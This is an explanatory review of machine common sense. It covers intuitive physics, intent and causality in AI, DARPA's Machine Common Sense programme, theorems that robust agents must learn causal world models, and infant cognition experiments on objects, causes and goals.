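# Intuitive physics and intent understanding in machine common sense, and whether they help AI systems generalise

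## What is machine common sense, and what is it thought to consist of?

Common sense is the everyday understanding of objects, people and causes that nearly everyone shares and uses without instruction. The term "machine common sense" refers both to this understanding in a computer system and to the research that tries to produce it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, speculated about programs with common sense soon after the field began in the 1950s.

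People rarely put common sense into words, which makes it hard to teach to a machine. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, gives the example of the question "can an elephant fit through the doorway?" People can answer at once, although few have ever considered it before, and Gunning suggests that they do this by quickly simulating the scene in their minds.

Understanding a picture requires the same kind of inference. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a review that draws on computer vision and psychology, gives two examples from a single image of a room. A ketchup bottle stands upside down, and a viewer understands that somebody put it that way so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the opening. The room also contains a dog with nothing visible underneath it. Since a dog cannot float, the viewer concludes that it is on a glass table, which the computer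 vision methods of the time could hardly detect. Inferring the table requires only some knowledge of how objects fall, while explaining the bottle also requires a guess at what a person wanted.

Researchers disagree about what counts as common sense. Gunning includes the facts that an average adult knows, while Zhu and colleagues concentrate on abilities. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that scholars have no settled definition, but find they agree that a system with common sense should transfer its competence to new situations with little or no retraining.

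That requirement concerns generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A program trained on thousands of videos of small block towers, some of which collapse, has generalised a little if it then correctly predicts whether a new tower of the same kind will stand. A harder test is out of distribution, meaning that its cases differ systematically from the training data. Moore and colleagues, who are psychologists, set such a test. They let developers train their systems on some object shapes, then showed the systems shapes that had been missing from the training tools. The AI systems of 2022 often struggled with unfamiliar objects, which infants reason about without difficulty.

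### Collecting facts, or starting from infancy

For decades most researchers tried to write common sense down. The best-known result is Cyc, a project that by 2018 had spent 35 years encoding everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic. Gunning calls the effort impressive but judges that it never became generally useful, mainly because a logical symbol either applies to a thing or does not, whereas human concepts have fuzzy boundaries. Later projects gathered facts automatically. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), for example, had run continuously since January 2010 and had extracted 120 million beliefs from the web, such as that the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup, each with a degree of confidence. This approach scaled far better than hand-coding, but in Gunning's view it supported little beyond looking up simple answers. Gunning was arguing for a new programme, and wrote before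 large language models, which learn from web text differently, came into general use.

The other tradition starts from what infants can do before they speak. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that simulating a child's mind and then educating it might be easier than simulating an adult's. Developmental psychologists have since described early abilities to reason about objects, places and agents, meaning people, animals or machines that pursue goals. They usually also include number, geometry and social life. Children expect objects, for example, to hold together, to move along continuous paths and to start moving only when something touches them. Psychologists dispute whether these domains are separate systems or interact from birth, but they agree that the abilities appear early and that later learning builds on them.

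Gunning thought the infant-inspired approach could be put into practice with networks that learn from video by prediction. The network predicts the next frames, and its prediction is checked against the actual ones, so nobody has to label the video. Predicting every pixel had proved too difficult, but researchers made more progress by training networks to predict an internal encoding of the coming frames.

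A network of this kind contains a simple world model, the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, whether or not the system acts. One level of the Animal-AI Testbed, a collection of 900 tasks in a simulated 3D environment, shows why a world model is useful. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) describes how the agent's view goes dark for stretches of time in this level, so the agent must keep track of its environment until it can see again.

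### Five components

An adult walking into a kitchen understands more than a list of infant abilities covers. Zhu and colleagues propose five components of common sense: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility (FPICU). Most earlier work in computer vision focused on identifying what is in an image and where, whereas the five components concern why things are as they are and how people will use them.

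Zhu and colleagues put causality first in their scheme. Causal understanding means knowing what would change if something were altered or removed, as well as knowing what occurs together. They observe that cause and effect define most daily actions. A person can open a door with a hand, a hip or a foot, and these movements look very different, but each takes the door from closed to open. A system that has learned only the typical posture of people opening doors will miss the unusual cases.

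Intuitive physics is the ability to predict and judge everyday physical events without formal physics. For example, people use it to judge whether a pile of rocks will topple or which object is holding up another. It is causal understanding applied to matter. Understanding an object's function, or what someone can use it to do, builds on intuitive physics. Chairs are the standard example because they vary so much in shape that appearance doesn't reliably identify them, but all of them can support a seated person.

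The remaining two components deal with agents. Intent is the goal behind an agent's behaviour and the plan for reaching it. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, which helps explain why someone pursues one goal rather than another. Zhu and colleagues propose to estimate utility from behaviour, assuming that people choose nearly the best option with little effort and are not pretending. If a hungry person walks past a vending machine to reach a food truck further away, an observer can infer that the person prefers the truck's food enough to walk the extra distance. The inference fails if the person is pretending or did not notice the machine.

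Zhu and colleagues present the priority of causality as their opinion and support it by argument. They say that an observer who cannot reason about the causes of behaviour cannot understand intent, and that nobody can use a tool properly without foreseeing what it will do. That is plausible, but the components do not build on one another in a simple order, since a system can also infer function from intent. In one of their own examples, a food truck in low-resolution footage of a courtyard is too blurred to recognise, but because people's paths converge on it, a system can work out that something there serves hungry people.

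The five FPICU components also divide the subject differently from the psychologists' domains. Psychologists treat navigation as a core ability, but FPICU has no separate component for it. FPICU does have one for function, which psychologists tend to include in the domain of objects.

Zhu and colleagues group the components together because none of them is visible in pixels. A camera records light from surfaces, so no part of a kettle's image shows the water inside, that the kettle is for pouring, or that someone is about to make tea. They call such things the "dark matter" of vision, a term from cosmology, because physicists likewise infer unseen matter from its effects on what they can see. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had used the same metaphor two years earlier for common sense as a whole, in MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic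 common sense* (2018).

Darkness in this sense is the amount of unseen common sense an observer needs to recognise something, which is very little for a human face, more for a chair, and a great deal for the liquid in a closed kettle. An image can still contain evidence of what is hidden. The upside-down bottle is in plain view, and the observer has to supply only the reason for its position. Zhu and colleagues expect these hidden factors to stay the same from scene to scene while appearances change, so they expect systems that capture them to generalise better.

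### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

In October 2018 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited proposals for a programme that would pursue both traditions at once. The programme was part of AI Next, a $2 billion campaign, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018). DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), said that developers had to train or program an AI system carefully for every situation, and that the lack of common sense was "perhaps the most significant barrier" between such narrow systems and more general ones. DARPA hoped for a reusable store of common sense that would let a system enter new domains without much special training. It also wanted a check on whether a machine's actions were reasonable, especially in novel situations.

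One strand of the programme aimed to build systems that learn "like a research librarian", by reading the web. These systems had to answer five sets of questions from the Allen Institute about everyday events, objects and social behaviour. The target was 50% correct in the first year and 80% in the fourth.

The infant strand was more unusual. Its teams had to include developmental psychologists as well as AI researchers, and by the end of the programme their models were meant to match an 18-month-old's abilities with objects, agents and places. DARPA let teams build knowledge in or have the system learn everything from scratch, using symbols, probabilities, neural networks or any mixture of these.

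DARPA took its milestones from published experiments with children up to 18 months old and planned to test the models every six months at three levels: predicting events, learning the properties of a newly introduced object, agent or place, and solving problems. The first-year target was human-like performance on 30% of the prediction milestones. The fourth-year targets were 80% for prediction and 50% for problem solving. These were planning targets, and DARPA said it would not use them as the main basis for cutting a team's funding.

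The evaluators borrowed their main method from infant research. A violation-of-expectation test compares an observer's surprise at an impossible event with its surprise at a matched possible one. Psychologists infer a baby's surprise from how long it looks at the event. The AI systems had to rate each scene as plausible or implausible.

In one test that Moore and colleagues describe, an object crosses a room behind two screens with a gap between them. In the plausible version, it appears in the gap. In the implausible version, it disappears behind the first screen and emerges from behind the second without crossing the gap. The evaluators varied one feature at a time: whether there were screens, whether the object slid in a straight line, moved in depth or flew in an arc, and whether its type had been available for training. This gives 24 combinations, so evaluators can trace a low score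 to a particular difficulty. For training, developers could generate only plausible scenes, with only some of the shapes and movements used in the test.

Moore and colleagues reported in 2022 that the systems did better on plausible scenes when the object stayed in view throughout, and better with straight movement than with arcs. Some systems handled objects they hadn't been trained on better than others did. Every system was also biased towards calling scenes implausible. This bias affects how to interpret any score of this kind, because a program that calls every scene implausible will catch every impossible event. The evaluators therefore included scenes in which almost nothing happens, to measure how often each system wrongly called a scene implausible. Their paper was about test design and described the pattern of results without giving scores.

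A second evaluation team tested whether models understand agents. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, asked models to judge whether an agent's behaviour was plausible given its earlier actions, and found that recent deep-learning models did not reason as infants do. Another paper from the programme, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), reported success with a probabilistic model that had a theory of other minds built into its design. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, compared infants with neural networks and found that the networks again failed to capture what the infants knew.

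The results DARPA publicised came from robots. DARPA (2022) reported that a four-legged robot from Berkeley adapted to changing ground and that a two-legged one from Oregon State learned to walk with sloshing or shifting loads, both after training only in simulation. A robot hand, also trained only in simulation, succeeded in more than 93% of its grasps on real objects new to it, compared with 78% for existing methods. The grasping result is direct evidence of generalisation to new objects but weaker evidence about common sense. Adjusting a grip or a gait is very different from understanding why an object cannot pass through a wall, and the announcement reported no test of whether such understanding produced the gain.

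DARPA planned for the programme to run for 48 months from June 2019, but in 2022 the evaluators expected it to end in 2024, with about 40 tasks complete. The test environment is still public, and CACI's *Machine Common Sense Documentation* (2024) covers a version from February of that year. David Moore, the lead author of the 2022 evaluation paper, gave a retrospective talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, while on a fellowship at Stanford in 2023–24. According to its abstract, the talk would discuss weaknesses that the programme had exposed in current AI. The abstract contains no scores, so it does not show whether any team reached the 2018 targets.

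The summary of a podcast interview with Moore, Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), describes the language models of early 2025 as increasingly intelligent but still without a baby's ability to generalise to novel situations non-verbally and without further training. *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a talk later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, attributed the difficulty partly to testing. It said that AI systems had passed human scores on many benchmarks of humanlike thinking but still struggled with real tasks that required the same abilities, perhaps because AI researchers had neglected the experimental controls that psychologists use with babies and animals.

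## Why might understanding physics, function, causes and goals help a system generalise?

A system can score well on a benchmark and still fail at similar real tasks if it relies on cues that happen to work only in the benchmark. The main argument for machine common sense is that physics, function, causes and goals are more dependable cues. It runs as follows:

1. Appearances vary greatly from scene to scene, whereas the laws of physics, the uses of objects, the effects of actions and the ways in which people pursue goals vary much less.
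2. A prediction that depends only on what stays the same remains accurate when everything else changes.
3. A system that understands physics, function, causes and goals can let its predictions depend on them.

Such a system should therefore do better in scenes unlike its training data than a system that relies on appearance.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these factors are stable because gravity is constant and people design their surroundings to common conventions. Switches turn things on and off, and doors open when someone turns the knob. A robot that has learned what a switch does in one house could therefore use a switch of a different shape in another.

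They also expect a system to need less data to learn these factors, because they are more consistent than appearance. And they expect abstract knowledge to correct perception, just as perception corrects knowledge. In one example, a program reconstructs an office in three dimensions from a photograph. Working from the image alone, it can leave objects floating in the air. When it also has to make the scene physically stable, it finds what each object rests on.

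As evidence about transfer, Zhu and colleagues describe virtual escape rooms built by Edmonds and colleagues. Players must find every combination of lever pushes that opens a door. The next room looks different, but the scheme connecting levers to lock is the same. People performed close to the best possible level and benefited from earlier practice even when a room had an extra lever. Of six reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards, only one benefited from practice, and only under one of the two schemes tested. Zhu and colleagues conclude that systems built in the usual way cannot learn an abstract causal scheme, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a few algorithms that began with no other experience.

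Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that "while a task may be new, physics still works the same way." Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN practised for about 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. A later version reached 96%, but it too needed far more practice than people do. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert for two minutes and roughly matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of play.

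Lake and colleagues suggest that people learn so fast because they see objects that move and collide and can infer what an expert is trying to do. Someone who watches the expert avoid the birds can guess that they are dangerous without having to die first. People can also switch to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while DQN would need retraining.

A reviewer told Lake and colleagues that the Frostbite comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to the game. They agreed, and replied that machines need such prior knowledge too, whether designers build it in or the machine learns it. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens Frostbite as evidence that understanding physics and goals in particular helps, because the human players may also have benefited from knowing how video games usually work.

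### An example with falling towers

An invented example shows how stable knowledge helps and why a system may fail to learn it. Suppose a program must predict whether block towers will topple, and half of them do. In the training videos, most of the unsteady towers happen to be red, so a rule based on colour is right 90% of the time. A rule based on the centre of mass is right 85% of the time, because it misses some hidden differences between blocks. A program trained for accuracy may therefore learn the colour rule. If the colours then become random and nothing else changes, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the centre-of-mass rule's accuracy stays at 85%.

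| Rule | Original training videos | Videos with random colours | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Centre of mass | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A program that minimises its errors on the original videos will rely on colour, even if it is given both colour and the centre of mass. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, colour is right in about 61% of the cases where they disagree, so always following colour produces the fewest errors in training. Learning to use the centre of mass reduces errors only if the training data are more varied.

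Some training methods try to exploit such variety. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, favours features that predict the answer in the same way in every training environment. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most such methods, including this one, did about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of difficult shifts in data. The paper's own method, derived from causal relations, improved on ordinary training in almost all the datasets. Stable features may help a system generalise a great deal, but they are difficult to find.

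The centre-of-mass rule has limits too. If somebody glues the blocks together, an overhanging block may stay where it is. The rule may also fail for towers far more lopsided than any in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a predictor using causal features is optimal, but only for values of those features that occur in the training data.

When a system does have to relearn, causal knowledge could still save time, since the system might need to update only the part that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) examined this for models of one cause and one effect. The causal model adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause.

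### What a robust agent must have learned

Invariance shows that knowing the stable factors would be enough for a system to generalise. A system without this knowledge might still generalise by using some other stable cue, such as the outline of a tower. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system could not generalise across a very wide range of changes without this knowledge.

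In the theorem, the environment is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. A shift is an intervention on the network, such as moving an object or fixing a variable at one value. The agent is robust if it still chooses nearly as well as possible after a shift, given that it knows which shift occurred. According to the theorem, an observer who knows the payoffs and sees what a robust agent chooses under enough shifts can reconstruct the causal network from those choices. The agent's way of choosing must therefore contain that information.

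The proof needs strong assumptions. The decision must not alter the variables that determine the payoff, just as a forecast does not alter the weather. There must be no single way of choosing that is best in every environment. The agent must perform well under every local change to any variable, and under every random mixture of such changes. The theorem then holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which some variable never affects the average payoff.

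The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a tower falls, and the observer wants to know the probability *p* that it falls when its base is loose. The observer sets up a mixture: with probability *q* someone loosens the base, and otherwise someone props the tower up so that it cannot fall. The tower then falls with probability *qp*, so an ideal agent predicts a fall only when *qp* is above one half. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. (If *p* is below one half, the observer instead mixes in a tower that someone has knocked over.)

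Repeating the procedure with a firm base gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the base influences the fall. By testing each variable this way while holding the others fixed, the observer can recover the whole network of causes that affect the payoff. An imperfect agent switches slightly too early or too late, which makes the reconstruction approximate and may hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly as well as possible under these shifts.

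If a system must learn the causal network to be robust, its training data must contain enough information to determine that network. Records of what occurs together usually do not contain enough. A learner that has seen only the original tower videos has no guaranteed way to tell that colour is irrelevant. It needs experiments, data from changed environments or extra assumptions.

### New goals in the same environment

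In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. In this setting, the agent's actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible probability of success. The world model is a list of probabilities *P*, each the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

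This proof also relies on a switch between choices. Imagine a robot that can rebuild a tower and push it as often as it likes. It must push the tower 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two results: at most *r* falls, or more than *r* falls. If each push topples the tower with probability 0.7, an ideal robot bets on more than *r* falls while *r* is small, and switches when *r* reaches about 70. An observer who varies *r* can thus read off the probability. For a less than ideal agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

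√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, this gives an error of at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Competence over longer sequences therefore requires a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception, because when *P* is very small the error can be much larger than *P*. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered models with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

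Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. An agent that wants light or noise needs to know only that the button produces both. If somebody removes the lamp or the buzzer, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp.

### Replies and extensions from 2025 and 2026

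Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. The extended theorem also requires agents to be competent at far fewer goals. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that do affect the environment. The paper itself shows how an agent with a causal model can plan without knowing which shift has occurred, by tracking the probability of each.

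Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that if an agent sees only part of its surroundings, even good average performance requires a memory that distinguishes between situations with different likely futures. Nayebi also shows that perfect knowledge of what each action tends to do does not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. To perform well, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

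A single task may test very little of a system's knowledge of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment's rules can require 1,900 separate probabilities.

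These theorems do not directly address other people's goals. In the 2025 theorem, a person with fixed habits could be part of the environment, and a list of what the person does in each situation would be enough. The list fails if the person usually wants tea but wants coffee today. In the 2024 theorem, that change is an intervention on the person's goal. An agent that is robust to it, and to the other shifts the theorem requires, must therefore have information about how the goal causes the behaviour.

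A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes giving a system an explicit model of its partners, because a simple predictor treats the effects of their behaviour as noise. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) suggests that a dedicated component may be unnecessary. Agents that learned to cooperate with different partners came to represent each partner's abilities internally, even when the partner was new to them. This happened only when the agents could influence who did which task, which fits Nayebi's point that competence requires only the distinctions that matter for the task. However, the study concerned partners' abilities, and the result may not extend to their goals.

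### How much the theorems prove

The theorems concern the information contained in an agent's behaviour, so an agent can satisfy them without a separate part that makes predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhihui Zhu, 2026) explains how a single model can both make predictions and choose actions. An agent's model of the world also doesn't have to resemble human understanding. The 2025 theorem requires accurate probabilities of moving between states, which an agent could have without any concept of an object or a force.

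The theorems also don't show where the knowledge comes from. Designers could build it in, or the agent could acquire it while becoming competent. Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes a key motivation for "model-free" training, in which an agent learns what to do without explicitly learning a world model. But if every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, a model-free agent that becomes general enough will contain one too. The case for deliberately building a world model must therefore rest on practical advantages, such as learning from fewer examples.

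A large network may well acquire such knowledge without anyone intending it. Richens and Everitt cite work by Li and colleagues, who trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

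A partial model can also be enough, since real systems rarely face every shift that the 2024 theorem considers. If only the colours of the towers will change, a program just needs to ignore colour. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible, to obtain partial world models from language models, with the aim of making an agent's search more efficient.

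*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) points out that a system computes its explicit predictions from inputs it already has, so a decision based on those predictions cannot be more accurate than the best possible decision based on the inputs alone. Predicting may still help a real network, because the best possible decision rule can be very hard to learn directly.

### What would count as evidence

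The theorems do not show that this understanding helps practical systems, so that claim has to be tested by experiment. A transfer test compares two systems that are equally accurate on familiar cases after surface cues change, for example with new colours, layouts or objects. The claim is supported if the system that better understands physics or goals loses less accuracy. A high score alone does not support it, because a large training set may have contained similar cases.

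Researchers can also measure sample efficiency, the number of examples a system needs to learn a new task. They have to count earlier experience too, which the Frostbite comparison does not do adequately. A fairer test would give both systems the same amount of earlier training and vary only whether that training covered physics or goals.

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. Understanding is hard to isolate this way because adding a physics simulator or a prediction task often also adds data, computation or network size, any of which could explain an improvement. To test a robot that has learned to predict video, researchers could train an identical network on the same frames in shuffled order, so that it receives the same images but cannot learn how objects move. In a large network with no separate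 physics component, they could disable an internal representation, much as the Othello researchers altered one. If either change reduces performance as much on familiar cases as on new ones, the understanding is useful but has no special role in generalisation.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) comes close to such an ablation. It uses matched data to compare models that have a graph of which variables influence which with models that lack one. When the models could observe everything, the graph had no direct effect on errors outside the training distribution. But it limited the spread of errors when the models could observe only part of the scene, and it helped when the layout changed. These models received the correct graph, so the gains show the value of having causal knowledge. The paper describes learning robust causal representations from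 low-level sensors, with few chances to intervene, as "practically intractable".

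## What do infants and adults understand about objects, causes and goals?

The case for machine common sense takes people as its model and assumes that they understand objects, causes and goals, and use this understanding in new situations. Psychologists have often looked for this understanding in infants, who have had little time to learn and no instruction. They can more easily test in adults whether people rely on it in new situations.

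### How researchers measure an infant's surprise

Infants cannot answer questions, and before about four months they do not reach for objects either. But they do look, and they tend to look longer at something new than at something they have seen many times. The violation-of-expectation method, which DARPA's evaluators adapted for machines, builds on this tendency. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, describe the usual procedure:

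1. The infant watches one event repeatedly. Either every infant sees the same number of repetitions (familiarisation), or the repetitions continue until the infant's looking time has fallen, usually by half (habituation).
2. The experimenters change the scene and show two new events, one possible and one impossible. They design the pair so that the impossible event looks no newer than the possible one. Sometimes it looks more familiar.
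3. An observer times how long the infant looks at each event. A trial ends when the infant looks away, typically for two seconds. Some infants see the impossible event first and others see it second.
4. The researchers compare the looking times. If infants look longer at the impossible event, that is initial evidence that they expected something else. Control experiments then test whether some visual difference could explain the result.

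The "impossible" event may also be one that is merely odd, such as a person taking a pointless detour.

### Hidden and solid objects

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method in 1985 to test whether five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists. The infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen completed its full swing, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had seen that movement many times. Jean Piaget, who judged infants by whether they searched for hidden things, had thought this knowledge appeared no earlier than about eight months.

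Infants may simply prefer to watch the full swing because it contains more movement. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants of about the same age looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box made it impossible. Baillargeon's control experiments, with no box in the way, had found no such preference, so the results conflict.

In 1992 Spelke and colleagues tested whether four-month-olds expect one solid object to stop another. The infants watched a ball drop behind a screen, then saw it resting on the floor once the screen was removed. The experimenter then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. Infants looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor, beneath the shelf, than when it lay on the shelf. The same series of experiments found no sign that infants this young understood gravity or inertia. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations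 in the human adult brain* reports that other studies have found infants do look longer at objects floating in mid-air at some point in their first year. Intuitive physics thus seems to develop piece by piece, and infants may understand solidity before falling.

### Seeing one thing cause another

Albert Michotte, a Belgian psychologist, found in the 1940s that adults see causation in simple displays. In one display, a shape moves until it touches a second shape and stops, and the second immediately moves off. Observers have a strong impression that the first shape launched the second. If the second shape pauses before moving, or if the first stops short of it, the impression weakens or disappears, and observers see two separate movements.

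The shapes are only images, so no force passes between them in any version. The launching effect therefore shows which patterns of movement people take, sometimes wrongly, to be causal.

Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested six-month-olds for the effect in 1987. One group became used to a film of a launch, and another to a film with a delay at the moment of contact. Each group then saw its film in reverse. Reversal changes the direction of movement equally in both films, but it also turns the pusher into the object pushed only in the launch. Infants regained more interest in the reversed launch, which suggests that they had registered which object did the pushing. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) point out in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* that younger infants notice gaps and delays, but that there is no evidence they see collisions between objects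 as causal.

### Seeing goals in movement

Adults also see goals in the movement of simple shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 students to describe it, and all but one told a story about living beings who chased, fought or hid from each other. Because the shapes had no goals, the study can't show whether people infer goals correctly, but it does show how readily they explain movement by intent, even with little information.

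Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as aimed at an object. In her 1998 experiment, infants aged six and nine months repeatedly watched a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swapped places. In the test events, the person reached either to the old place, which now held the other toy, or to the new place for the original toy. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes how infants of both ages looked longer when she reached for the other toy, although her hand followed the familiar path. Infants did not respond this way to similar movements by an inanimate object.

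Other researchers have repeated this result many times, with grasping, pointing and non-human agents. But the test event with the new toy is also the one with the familiar path, so infants who simply preferred to watch the familiar path would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of toy and place. Looking times depended mainly on whether the path was familiar, regardless of the toy. Pupils widen when a person processes something demanding or unexpected, but the infants' pupil recordings were inconclusive. Of the seven teams that analysed them, two found no significant effect and the other five disagreed about which effects were present.

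A similar problem arose when researchers measured whether infants look ahead to where a hand is going. One experiment found that 11-month-olds expect a hand to go to the same object after the objects swap places. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, repeated it in several laboratories and found that infants expected the hand to repeat its earlier path rather than follow the object. Infants might still notice afterwards that a person has chosen a different object. But predicting an action is closer to what a robot working beside a person would need, and the evidence that infants use goals to predict actions is weaker.

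### Goals and effort

People usually expect others to pursue goals without wasted effort. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds have this expectation. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test event, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the larger circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement. A control group that had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such preference.

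*Teleological Stance*, a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind, supports the finding. The average effect across 36 experimental conditions was 0.43 standard deviations, while the 17 control conditions showed no effect. The true effect may be smaller, because there were signs of publication bias, where studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

Infants might learn to expect efficient action by acting themselves. According to *The sticky mittens paradigm*, six-month-olds who can already reach and grasp respond to a change of goal in Woodward's test, and those who are better at reaching also predict other people's reaches better. In some experiments, three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, treated reaches as aimed at objects only after a few minutes of wearing Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys.

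Liu and colleagues ran five experiments with 152 infants to test whether three-month-olds could show such understanding without training. In each main condition, the infants watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the person reached either straight to the ball or along the old curved path.

When the person wore a glove and picked up the ball, infants looked at the two reaches for about the same time. Liu and colleagues suspected that grasping is hard to understand from sight alone, because nobody can see an object's weight or the force of a grip. They replaced grasping with a simpler action, in which the ball lit up as soon as the person touched it. Infants now looked at the curved reach for about 15 seconds and the straight one for about 12. The difference disappeared when the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball and the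 light came on half a second later, much as gaps and delays weaken Michotte's launching effect. A preregistered replication with 52 new infants gave the same results.

The result suggests that infants link causes and goals very early, because they noticed the wasted effort only when the reach seemed to bring something about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that infants may simply have noticed that an obstacle had gone from the path of a familiar reach, without expecting people to be efficient. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) combined data from eight papers on 650 infants who could not yet reach. The infants responded most strongly when contact produced a visible effect and when the evidence for the person's goal was unambiguous. These features mattered more than other differences between the experiments, including training with mittens.

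### Is longer looking only a response to novelty?

Critics of the method have long argued that infants respond to the appearance of an event, such as its colour, brightness or movement, and that psychologists mistake this for reasoning. Kunin and colleagues tested the criticism on 76 experiments about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They calculated two differences for each experiment:

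- The response to the unexpected is the looking time for the first unexpected event minus that for the first expected event.
- The response to visual novelty is the looking time for the first expected event minus that for the last repetition of the familiar event.

On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at visually new events than at familiar ones. These two differences did not vary with the same conditions, as they should have if infants responded only to appearance. Habituation produced a larger response to visual novelty than familiarisation did, but not a larger response to the unexpected. Studies of younger infants found a larger response to the unexpected, but not to visual novelty. Individual infants who lost interest in the repetitions faster looked longer at visually new events, but not at unexpected ones.

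This is good evidence that longer looking at impossible events is more than a reaction to visual change. It also fits a study of adult brains, cited by Kunin and colleagues, in which unexpected events of the same kind did not affect early visual areas the way a mere visual change might. However, the analysis cannot show whether infants have a general idea of solidity or have learned from many examples that things rarely pass through each other.

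The average effect was also small, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the average experiment had only 25 infants, so a single experiment can easily miss or exaggerate the effect. One test found signs of publication bias and another did not. Corrections for bias reduced the estimate to between 0.17 and 0.23, still reliably above zero. Most of the experiments concerned agents. The sample does not include the original experiments by Baillargeon, Spelke, Woodward or Gergely. It does include the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results.

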